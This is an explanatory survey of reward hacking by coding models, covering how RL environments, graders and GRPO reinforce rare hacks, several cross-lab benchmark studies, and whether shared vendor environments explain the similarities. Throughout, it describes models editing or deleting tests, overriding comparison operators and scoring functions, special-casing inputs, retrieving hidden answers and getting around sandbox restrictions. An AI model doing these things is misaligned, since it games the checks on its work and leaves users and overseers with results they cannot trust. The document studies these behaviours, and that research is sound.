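# Shared reinforcement-learning environments and benchmarks as a source of reward hacking across AI labs

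## How coding models are trained and how reward hacking arises

In machine learning, reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The problem is older than language models, but it became conspicuous in the ones that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train to write and repair software, known as coding models. In 2024 and 2025, coding models from several companies edited the tests meant to check their work, tampered with the scoring programs, or looked up the answers. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by an independent evaluation group, gives examples from OpenAI's o3 and mentions similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These companies compete and train their models separately, so the resemblance needs explaining, and all the proposed explanations depend on how the training works.

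### A bug fix as a training task

Suppose a date library crashes whenever it parses 29 February. A user reports the bug in an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub. A maintainer writes a fix and a few new tests and submits both as a pull request, which the project merges. To turn this into a training task, an engineer restores the repository (the project's files and their history) to the commit, or saved snapshot, just before the fix. The engineer then gives the model the text of the issue and asks it to resolve the bug, withholding the fix and the new tests.

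A language model takes in and returns only text, so it needs a harness, fixed software that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. In the loop described in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), the harness first sends the model the task and a list of tools. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a command to open a file, the harness executes it, appends the output to the history and queries the model again. The attempt ends when a reply contains no tool call. The full record of reasoning, actions and results is called the trajectory.

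A grader, which can be a program or a model, then scores the attempt. Here the grader is a set of unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour of the code. Some tests failed before the maintainer's fix and must now pass, such as the one checking that the parser accepts 29 February. Others already passed and must still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

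A reinforcement-learning (RL) environment is the setting in which this training happens, including its files and tools. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for the research group Epoch AI, found that the terminology isn't settled. Strictly, a task is a prompt plus a grader, and the environment is what surrounds them. In practice, people build and sell them together, and a coding environment often holds exactly one task, so "environment" commonly refers to the whole package.

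The repository-repair format comes from the benchmark *SWE-bench*, for which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then ran the tests before and after each fix and discarded any task where no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. Besides the tests for the fix itself, tasks have a median of 51 tests that check whether existing behaviour still works.

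In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) generates such tasks automatically and accepts a grader if it rejects the broken repository and passes the repaired one. This checks the grader on only two submissions, so it may still misjudge others that a model produces. The tests can also fail to match the instruction. In one task the Qwen Team examined, the issue concerned a package that failed to import when an optional dependency was missing, but the tests exercised unrelated plasma-physics calculations.

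Developers know about this problem and add checks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an "ambiguity judge", which checks for tests that enforce requirements the specification does not justify, and a "verifier-strength judge", which checks for tests too weak to enforce the requested behaviour. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that achieving this takes "many many iterations".

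### One package, three uses

A lab can use the finished package for reinforcement learning or as a benchmark. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task many times, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In a benchmark, the attempts run the same way, but the lab records the scores without changing the weights.

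The remaining use is to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example outputs. *SWE-smith* (2025) uses the common method, in which a strong model attempts the tasks and a student model trains only on the trajectories that resolved them. This is also distillation, because the examples come from another model. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to be more interested in SFT than in RL, since large RL pipelines are hard to build.

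Coding benchmarks and training environments are often the same kind of object, used either to score models or to train them. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 training examples alongside their benchmark, SWE-bench, drawing them from 37 other repositories so that no test task would leak into training. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) supplied real GitHub tasks with executable tests for training agents, and used SWE-bench to score them.

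Labs have since scaled up this format. For *GLM-5* (2026), a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, developers built over 10,000 environments from real issues and pull requests in nine programming languages. The training environments for *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a model from the startup Prime Intellect, accept tasks in the formats of SWE-smith and the benchmark Multi-SWE-bench. Keeping test tasks out of training, as Jimenez and colleagues did, prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it does not fix flaws in how the tasks are built, such as answer leaks, which can appear in both training and test tasks.

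### What counts as a hack

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear definition of reward hacking in a toy setting. Models get an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its checking program in another, and can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the checking program reports success. The true reward, which the researchers compute separately and never show to the model, is 1 if the arithmetic is right. Reward hacking is a trajectory with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0.

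Repository repair has no such second grader, and the definition also misses a case. A model that finds the maintainer's fix online and pastes it in has submitted correct code, so the attempt succeeds if judged only by its outcome. The Qwen Team still counts this as reward hacking because of how the model obtained the patch, as do most writers on coding models. Reward hacking in the usual sense therefore includes both incorrect code that passes and correct code that the model copied when it was supposed to work out the fix itself.

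Most authors also use "reward hacking" loosely, for behaviour both during and after training. Strictly speaking, a model can hack a reward only during training, when it is receiving one. METR points out that a model under evaluation gets no reward, and treats cheating there as evidence of what the model learned earlier. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) prefer "specification gaming" for behaviour after training.

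An exploit is a particular way of hacking the reward, and four exploits recur in coding. The crudest is editing the tests. In the leap-day task, a model could delete the failing test or change its expected result. This works if the grader runs the test files as the model left them.

A model can also override the grader without editing the tests. METR recorded o3 replacing the equality operator in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, so that any comparison between its output and the correct answer returned true. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) classifies both test-editing and grader-overriding as tampering, because both change what the grader measures without improving the solution.

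Special-casing means writing code that recognises the test inputs. For example, the code might return the expected value for 29 February 2024 but crash in any other leap year. Anthropic found this behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release, along with some editing of tests. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributes the behaviour to reward hacking during RL training.

The last of the four is retrieving the answer. When o3 was asked to write a fast routine for a graphics processor, it traced back through the running program to find the correct result, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned that. In repository tasks, the answer is usually the original fix. The Qwen Team shows one trajectory in which a model identified the pull request that had fixed the bug it was asked to fix, then requested the code changes from GitHub.

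### How training amplifies a rare hack

The training algorithm receives the score but no information about how the model earned it. For example, in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, the model attempts the same task several times. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the effect.

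Say the model attempts the leap-day task eight times. Seven attempts are honest and fail. The eighth rewrites the failing test and passes. The rewards are seven 0s and a 1, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The hack gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65. Each honest failure gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about −0.38. (As *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, points out, the estimate depends on which convention for the standard deviation the programmer picks. The sample version gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

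*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the general rule for pass-or-fail rewards. If a share p of attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)).

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
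| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Training reinforces the hack most strongly while it is still rare. The bottom row shows a different problem. When seven of eight attempts hack, the one honest attempt that fails receives a penalty of −2.65.

The formula treats hacks and honest solutions alike. If one attempt hacks and another repairs the parser properly, both get +1.73. The problem arises on tasks the model can seldom solve, where hacks may be the only attempts that pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour fits this. According to Anthropic, the special-casing typically appeared after the model had tried and failed several times to write a general solution.

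If no attempt finds the exploit and all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. In Mroueh's idealised analysis, each round of training reweights outputs the starting model could already produce, and the proof that passing outputs become more common assumes that their initial probability is above zero. Real training is less strict, since a habit learned on one task can carry over to another. Learning an exploit still depends partly on the luck of finding it. An exploit that occurs in 1% of attempts has about an 8% chance of appearing in a group of eight and about a 47% chance in a group of 64. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by RL alone on a puzzle with an editable checker, only two learned to hack it.

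Reinforcement learning can also amplify shortcuts in large-scale training. The Qwen Team trained a model on repository tasks after removing later commits from the history and cutting network access wherever the task did not need it. In a run without monitoring, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, 29% of that model's attempts passed with a shortcut that the team's monitor flagged, and 40% passed without a flagged shortcut. When the team penalised flagged shortcuts during training, the first figure fell to 0.6% and the second rose to 61%.

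Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models from multiple developers on tasks with built-in loopholes. Each pair was a model before and after RL training for reasoning. The later model exploited the loopholes more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%, and the increase was far larger on coding tasks than on others. Some of the increase comes from added skill, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough to cheat on the more complicated tasks.

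### Three explanations for the resemblance

Three explanations could account for why models from different labs hack rewards in similar ways. Under the shared-source explanation, the models trained on the same environments or benchmarks, or on copies of them. Under the convergent-pressure explanation, optimising against imperfect graders produces the same exploits even when labs share nothing. Under the inheritance explanation, models learn to reward hack from other models' outputs or from text that describes reward hacking.

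All three explanations can be true of the same exploit. A model might first encounter test-editing in another model's trajectories, then try it in a flawed environment that a vendor also sold to a rival lab. RL would make it frequent in both labs' models. GRPO's arithmetic describes how a hack becomes more frequent once it appears in an attempt and the grader accepts it. The explanations differ over how the hack got into those first attempts, and over whether the labs' graders shared a flaw because they came from the same source.

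## What models from different labs did, and how alike it was

Much of the public evidence comes from outside evaluators, who ran several companies' models on their own tasks and searched the trajectories for hacks. METR's June 2025 post is one of the most detailed early accounts, though nearly all of its detail is about one model, OpenAI's o3.

### o3 on METR's tasks

METR ran o3 on two suites. HCAST is a large collection of software tasks, many of them scored only as pass or fail. RE-Bench is a small set of open-ended problems in AI research engineering, such as making a program run faster. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of HCAST runs. On RE-Bench it hacked more than 43 times as often, in roughly 30% of runs, and on one task it hacked in every run METR generated.

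METR isn't sure why the amount of reward hacking differs so much between the suites. On RE-Bench the model could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have made the model more likely to try. RE-Bench tasks are also harder, and METR used a different harness for them.

METR's examples show o3 tailoring its exploits to each scorer. When its GPU routine returned the answer the scorer had already computed, o3 also switched off the synchronisation step that the scorer's timer relied on, so the routine seemed to take almost no time. When it redefined how equality was tested, it returned a dummy object of the right shape to pass the scorer's other checks. o3 presumably carried over only the general approach from training.

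Asking o3 not to reward hack made little difference. METR ran one RE-Bench task 20 times under each of several prompts and counted how often o3's first reply described a plan to hack. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeats METR's figures: 80% with the original prompt, 70% with "Please do not reward hack" added, and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. With 20 runs per prompt, these differences could easily be noise.

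METR believes reward hacking is "not isolated to any one model or developer", and has also seen it in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had not measured how often each model hacked, but its impression was that o3 did so substantially more than earlier models. The post is good evidence that models from two labs hack, but weak evidence about how similar their hacking is.

### Three kinds of likeness

Two models can be alike in how often they hack, in the kinds of exploit they use, or in their exploit profiles (the mix of exploits each uses). These similarities are easy to confuse.

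Suppose model A and model B each hack in 10 of 100 attempts. Model A edits the tests nine times and special-cases once, while model B does the reverse. They have the same hacking rate and use the same kinds of exploit, but their profiles are nearly opposite. A model C that hacks in 60 of 100 attempts, with 54 test edits and 6 special cases, has the same profile as model A but six times the hacking rate.

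Rates of reward hacking are poor evidence of where the behavior came from, because a lab can change them late in training. The Qwen Team's penalty, for example, nearly eliminated flagged shortcuts. A shared kind of exploit is only slightly better evidence, because most coding tasks have test files and expected outputs, and a model searching for a shortcut will tend to find them. A close match between models' exploit profiles would be stronger evidence, especially if it included unusual exploits that few models would find independently.

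### ImpossibleBench: similar rates, different profiles

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) compared eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba on tasks that no honest attempt could pass, so each model's pass rate was its hacking rate.

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (a human-checked subset of SWE-bench) and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests to contradict the written specification in one of two ways. A "one-off" alteration changes the expected result of a single test. In the leap-day task, for example, the expected result for 29 February might become 1 March. A "conflicting" alteration keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so the parser would have to return both dates for the same input.

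For the repository tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on both the maintainer's fix and the unrepaired code, and dropped any task where either passed. This left 349 repository tasks and 103 contest problems, each in both versions.

The models could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times, with feedback on which tests had failed. The instructions forbade changing the tests and told the models to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the specification.

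GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks. On the conflicting ones, it passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. This similarity between the two labs' models depended on the set-up. When Zhong and colleagues let models end an attempt by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's pass rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%, while Opus 4.1's fell much less. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 hacked less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas OpenAI's newer models showed less improvement over its older ones.

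The hacks fell into four kinds:

- editing the tests;
- overloading comparison operators, so that a wrong value counts as equal to the expected one;
- recording extra state, so that the same input gives different outputs on different calls;
- special-casing the test inputs.

Each lab's models could be inventive in gaming tests. GPT-5 wrote a class whose instances compared equal to any string. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a counter to a database client so that the second call returned a different name from the first. o3 passed a test that required two objects to be both equal and unequal by making them unequal until the program had compared them for order, and equal afterwards.

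Claude Opus 4 then sorted the successful hacks by method. On the conflicting repository tasks, OpenAI models such as GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their hacks, while the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder again mostly edited the tests.

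These models had the same opportunities to hack and, in several cases, hacked at similar rates, but they chose different methods. This counts against the simplest version of the shared-source explanation, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models learned the same habits from the same environments and kept them. A shared source is still possible, because a lab could train on the same flawed environments as its rival and then specifically penalise test-editing, which would leave the other three methods in place. The OpenAI models' mix of methods would fit that explanation, but the experiment didn't test it.

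The match between Claude and Qwen3-Coder is also less informative than it looks. Editing the test is the most obvious way to pass an impossible one, and four categories are too coarse to show whether two models do it the same way.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) raises a further problem with counting test edits. Many of the hacks in ImpossibleBench correct a test that really is wrong, which breaks an explicit instruction but which a user might well welcome. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed an altered assertion and added a comment correctly explaining why the original had to hold. Some of the 79% may therefore reflect a willingness to fix bad tests more than a willingness to cheat.

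### EvilGenie: a third lab, and a different mix

Gabor and colleagues used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, most of them solvable. They gave each agent a folder with the problem, some of the tests and the script that runs them, and the agent could edit all of these. They withheld other tests to catch solutions that passed only the visible ones. Nine of the problems were "ambiguous", meaning the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement.

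Researchers compared three companies' coding agents, each in its own harness: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Behaviour | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded test answers, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Modified the test files, 145 clear problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
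| Hardcoded test answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

A heuristic solution handles many of the test cases without solving the problem in general, for example by always returning 0 for large inputs. Gabor and colleagues count such solutions as misaligned behaviour but do not call them reward hacking.

The percentages are based on very few hacks. On the clear problems, Codex hacked once, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI once. On the ambiguous problems, they hardcoded answers in four, three and two cases out of nine, respectively. These counts show that Google's agent used the same kind of exploit as the other two, but they are too small to rank the agents.

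Claude Code never modified the test files here, although Sonnet 4 belongs to the family that mostly edited tests in ImpossibleBench. Gabor and colleagues suggest that changing a wrong test makes more sense than changing one that is merely too strict. If so, a model's exploit profile can change from one benchmark to the next. Two models' profiles are comparable only when both faced the same tasks, preferably in the same harness.

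Similar-looking acts can also have different causes. Gemini CLI deleted the test script on several problems, each time after a correct solution had passed. This might look like tampering in a log, but Gabor and colleagues attribute it to training that teaches the model to clean up its own temporary files.

EvilGenie tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in the same harness. The rate of reward hacking showed no significant trend over time overall, though it tended to fall among Anthropic's reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a notably high rate on the clear problems, but o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates than it did on the ambiguous ones. The benchmark stayed the same while the models improved, so hacking may have moved to harder tasks that EvilGenie does not include.

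GPT-5's results on these tests show how much the hacking rate depends on the test. The table's METR figure of 18 hacks in 789 runs comes from METR's separate evaluation of GPT-5, which Gabor and colleagues cite.

| Test | GPT-5's hacking rate |
|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, repository tasks, one-off | 76% |
| ImpossibleBench, repository tasks, conflicting | 54% |
| The same tasks, with the option to flag for a human | 9% |
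| EvilGenie, ambiguous problems | 44% |
| ImpossibleBench, contest problems, one-off | 2.9% |
| METR, HCAST and RE-Bench together | 2.3% |
| EvilGenie, clear problems | 0.7% |

These rates are all for one model, and they differ by a factor of about 100. A gap of a few points between two labs' models on one benchmark means very little compared with that variation.

### What a shared test can reveal

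The choice of benchmark also limits which exploits can appear. When Zhong and colleagues hid the test files, hacking fell to nearly zero. Making the files read-only stopped models from editing the tests, but they could still special-case them. Two models with different tendencies would look identical on a task that allows only one exploit. This selection effect makes models tested on the same benchmark look more alike than they are.

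The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, used a language model to search its old evaluation logs for hacks and had people check the successful ones it found. In one of the benchmarks, CVE-Bench, an agent must use a known software vulnerability to produce some effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive, but the grader checks only for the effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o skipped the vulnerability and kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding.

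CAISI found that o1, o3, o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had also passed CVE-Bench tasks without exploiting the intended vulnerability. On several tasks, models had found the same loophole. According to Hamin and Edelman, who introduce CAISI's findings, such hacks produced at least 4.8% of the results on this benchmark. The overlap mainly reflects a flaw in CVE-Bench and is weak evidence about training, because flooding a server is an obvious thing to try when the grader checks only whether the server is down.

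On CAISI's other benchmarks successful hacks were much rarer:

- On Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, GPT-5 found published solutions online three times and o3 once.
- On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code it was meant to fix.
- On the same benchmark, o4-mini passed five tasks by removing checks from the code or adding logic that served only the tests.

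Only OpenAI's models had these successes, but the counts are tiny, and CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases. Claude Opus 4 also looked at later commits in the repository history, which were visible because of a SWE-bench flaw that other users had reported, but CAISI found no case where it viewed the actual fix.

The failed attempts are more useful than the successful ones for comparing labs. On Cybench, all 14 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a challenge solved, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files, even though the grader restores those files before scoring. CAISI's graders rewarded neither tactic, so success did not determine which of these attempts were recorded. METR similarly saw models search for answers in a programming task that contained none.

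Including failed attempts reduces the selection effect but doesn't remove it, since a model can edit a test file only if it can reach one. The failed attempts show that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all had some tendency to edit tests. They can't show whether the three labs' models learned this in the same place, because changing a failing test is a fairly obvious idea that each could have learned separately.

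Differences between models are stronger evidence than similarities. The selection effect makes models' profiles look more alike, so a benchmark's limited set of exploits doesn't explain why models with the same opportunities to cheat behave differently, as they did in ImpossibleBench. The harness or the wording of the instructions might explain it, so comparisons that hold both constant are the most reliable.

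### The record in 2026

Hacking continued in 2026, and some of it became more elaborate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Rogero describes these hacks as attempts to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. The finding contrasts with the improvement that Gabor and colleagues saw in Anthropic's models, but is consistent with their warning that hacking may be moving to tasks outside their benchmark.

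OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also sought hidden grading material. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model METR had run on the same harness. On one task, the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough to make METR's estimate of its "time horizon" unreliable. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating attempts were counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR considers neither figure robust, and adds that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats.

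Anthropic's and OpenAI's models thus still behaved similarly, since both tried to get information that was hidden in the grading. The rates can't be compared, because MirrorCode and METR's time-horizon suite are different tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has better data for comparing rates. It covers five models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must break into a simulated system within set rules. Cheating there means going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules forbid.

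All five models tried to cheat, OpenAI's more often than Anthropic's. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's models mostly attacked systems other than the target or searched the internet for solutions, while Anthropic's more often got around the restrictions of the sandbox, the closed environment they were working in.

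AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and concluded that the details of training matter substantially. That fits all three explanations, because those details could be the environments, the penalties or the data. The tests also used security tasks, in which models are supposed to break into things and whether they cheated depends on which things they broke into, so the models may not behave the same way in ordinary coding.

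The studies Rogero compares give mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more. *ImpossibleBench* found that they do, except within the Claude family. An analysis by the coding company Cursor found the same, except for the GPT models. *SpecBench* found less hacking in more capable models.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured something different, which may explain the conflict. It gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser to an operating-system kernel, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that used the features together. It measured hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. Every model tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers, passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests.

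But most of that gap came from features that worked separately and failed together. For example, an agent would build a database that could handle grouping and joining but failed on queries that needed both. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. In the most extreme one, Codex was supposed to write a compiler and instead produced a 2,900-line table of precomputed outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The large gaps at every lab show that models fall short in similar ways when they can see only part of the grader. They are little use for comparing exploits across labs, because so few of the failures were exploits.

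The most recent broad comparison, *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Mercor, found few exploits. Fourteen models attempted 26 long engineering tasks eight times each, and reviewers found exploit attempts in 38 of the 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. Rates ranged from zero for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 5.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Two of the weakest models, Inkling and Beam 1.0, had the next highest rates, at 4.8% and 4.3%.

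OWE-Bench grades each submission on a separate machine with clean copies of the checking code, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. The low rate is therefore partly due to the benchmark being hard to exploit. Cole and colleagues also counted only actions whose purpose was clear from the commands alone.

The selection effect is visible here too, since looking at only one task would make three models seem to share a habit. That task, which accounted for ten of the 38 trials, required the agent to write a program that turns unfamiliar drawings into three-dimensional models. Inkling, Argon and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro all submitted programs that returned stored copies of the public examples, or pieces cut from them. Across the other 25 tasks, Kimi made no exploit attempts. Seven of Argon's eight remaining attempts hardcoded shortcuts for known functions in one software task,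 while Beam renamed unchanged starter code in four trials to get past a submission check.

### What the developers report

Developers publish their own figures on hacking in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release, and Gabor and colleagues summarise Anthropic's. On a set of coding tasks that Anthropic chose because they invite hacking, its classifier flagged 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as hacking, and 5% of runs failed hidden tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a few months later, both figures were 1%. Gabor and colleagues' own measurements changed in the same direction. However, Anthropic has not released the tasks and ran only Claude models on them, so its figures can't be used to compare it with other labs.

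*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledges cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". METR found this kind of disclosure somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI can detect such behaviour, but warned that a sharp drop in visible cheating could mean that models had learned to avoid detection.

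In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If both labs' cheating rates have fallen together, that is another similarity in their rates, and it could be due to better graders, penalties during training, or hacks that evaluators no longer catch.

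## The case for a shared source: who uses the same environments

Two labs can share training material without ever dealing with each other. Take the leap-day task. A vendor could sell the finished package to both labs, or both could download it from the same public dataset. They could build separate tasks on the pattern of SWE-bench and judge their progress by SWE-bench scores. Or they could run different repositories, prepared by the same method, in the same harness. The shared-source explanation covers all four levels of sharing:

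- environments from the same vendor;
- the same public datasets;
- the same benchmarks, used as training targets or as templates for new tasks;
- the same harnesses and construction recipes.

Two models that train on the same package encounter the same flaw in the same file, and could learn an identical exploit, even an odd one. If their labs share only a recipe, the models encounter the same kind of flaw in different repositories, which would explain why they learn the same kind of exploit but not much more. The public evidence of sharing is weakest for vendors, even though sharing there would explain the most. It is best for harnesses and recipes, which would explain the least.

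### What vendors sell, and to whom

Labs buy environments from specialist startups and from older data suppliers such as Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count more than 35 new companies selling environments. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, according to the people Barber and Denain interviewed, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

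A vendor can sell an environment to one lab exclusively or to several. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much. A lab that pays the ordinary price should therefore expect rivals to have the same tasks, including any flaws in the graders. This is the best evidence that vendors sell the same environments to several labs, and it comes from the sellers themselves, but it doesn't show how many labs pay extra for exclusivity.

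According to Kourabi and Patel, most of the startups they list keep their environments closed and serve labs under exclusive contracts. Almost all are seed-stage companies with fewer than 20 employees and focus on one to three customers. If they are right, two labs rarely train on the same startup's environments.

The big suppliers are better candidates for a shared source. Scale AI had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, and all the labs spent considerable sums with it until Meta absorbed most of the company and several labs largely stopped buying. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annual revenue at close to $1 billion. They say that suppliers of this kind earn most of their money from Western labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They believe Surge also sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, which would mean that one company supplies both American and Chinese labs. They credit access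 to RL environments with a large part of the improvement in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6.

But labs can buy from the same supplier without buying the same environments. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes five of Surge's datasets that were used to train an NVIDIA model. Each task in the coding dataset pairs an open-source repository at a fixed commit with a change request written by an expert. Hidden tests in SWE-bench's format grade the result. Mehta and Chen, who work at Surge, do not say which labs buy the coding dataset. They blocked network access during training and ran the tests in a fresh sandbox, which should stop a model from looking up the fix online or tampering with the test files. A buyer that runs the tasks in its own harness might not take the same precautions.

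Vendors often don't know how customers use their products. When Barber and Denain asked one founder whether customers used the environments for RL or to generate example solutions, the founder thought that would be pretty hard to answer. So even a vendor that sold the same environments to two labs might not know whether both had used them for RL.

Vendors can also carry advice on building environments from one lab to another. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic is often a new vendor's first customer and sometimes gives it such advice. The vendor could later use that advice in work for another lab, even if its contract forbids reselling the tasks. On the other hand, Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic requires vendors to use particular sandbox frameworks in most domains, which would make its environments less like other labs'.

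Labs also build environments themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Labs do this to avoid paying a vendor's margin and to keep their training priorities confidential, and because they know some domains, such as AI research, better than any contractor. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building an in-house data team to reduce its dependence on Surge, Mercor and Handshake. As a lab builds more of its own environments, a shared vendor becomes a weaker explanation for its models' behavior.

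Buyers give resistance to reward hacking top priority and try hard to keep exploitable environments out. One researcher told Barber and Denain that this was "the minimum", and gave as examples of reward hacking a model that searches for the solution online or checks out future commits. A shared environment passes the same exploit to two labs only if the vendor and both labs miss the flaw or find it too late.

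One common buying rule might let such flaws through. Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because a task that is never passed may be impossible. But if a model passes an impossible task once in 64 attempts by rewriting the tests, the task looks hard but feasible, and the buyer keeps it. In GRPO, that one pass would get an advantage of about +7.9, three times the advantage for one pass in eight. Labs that apply this rule to different environments could therefore select for the same kind of flaw. None of the interviewees reported this happening, and a buyer who reads the passing attempt would catch it.

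### Public datasets

Sharing is much easier to document among open-weight models, because their developers often name the sources of their training tasks. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) calls SWE-Gym the first publicly available executable environment for real-world software engineering. SWE-Gym appeared in December 2024 with 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories. *R2E-Gym* followed in April 2025, with 4,578 environments in the subset that avoids SWE-bench's repositories. SWE-smith offers about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, according to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025). Another collection, SWE-rebench, has 21,336 tasks. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) extended it to 32,079 ready-to-run tasks in 20 languages, plus more than 120,000 others with installation instructions, and released them for training.

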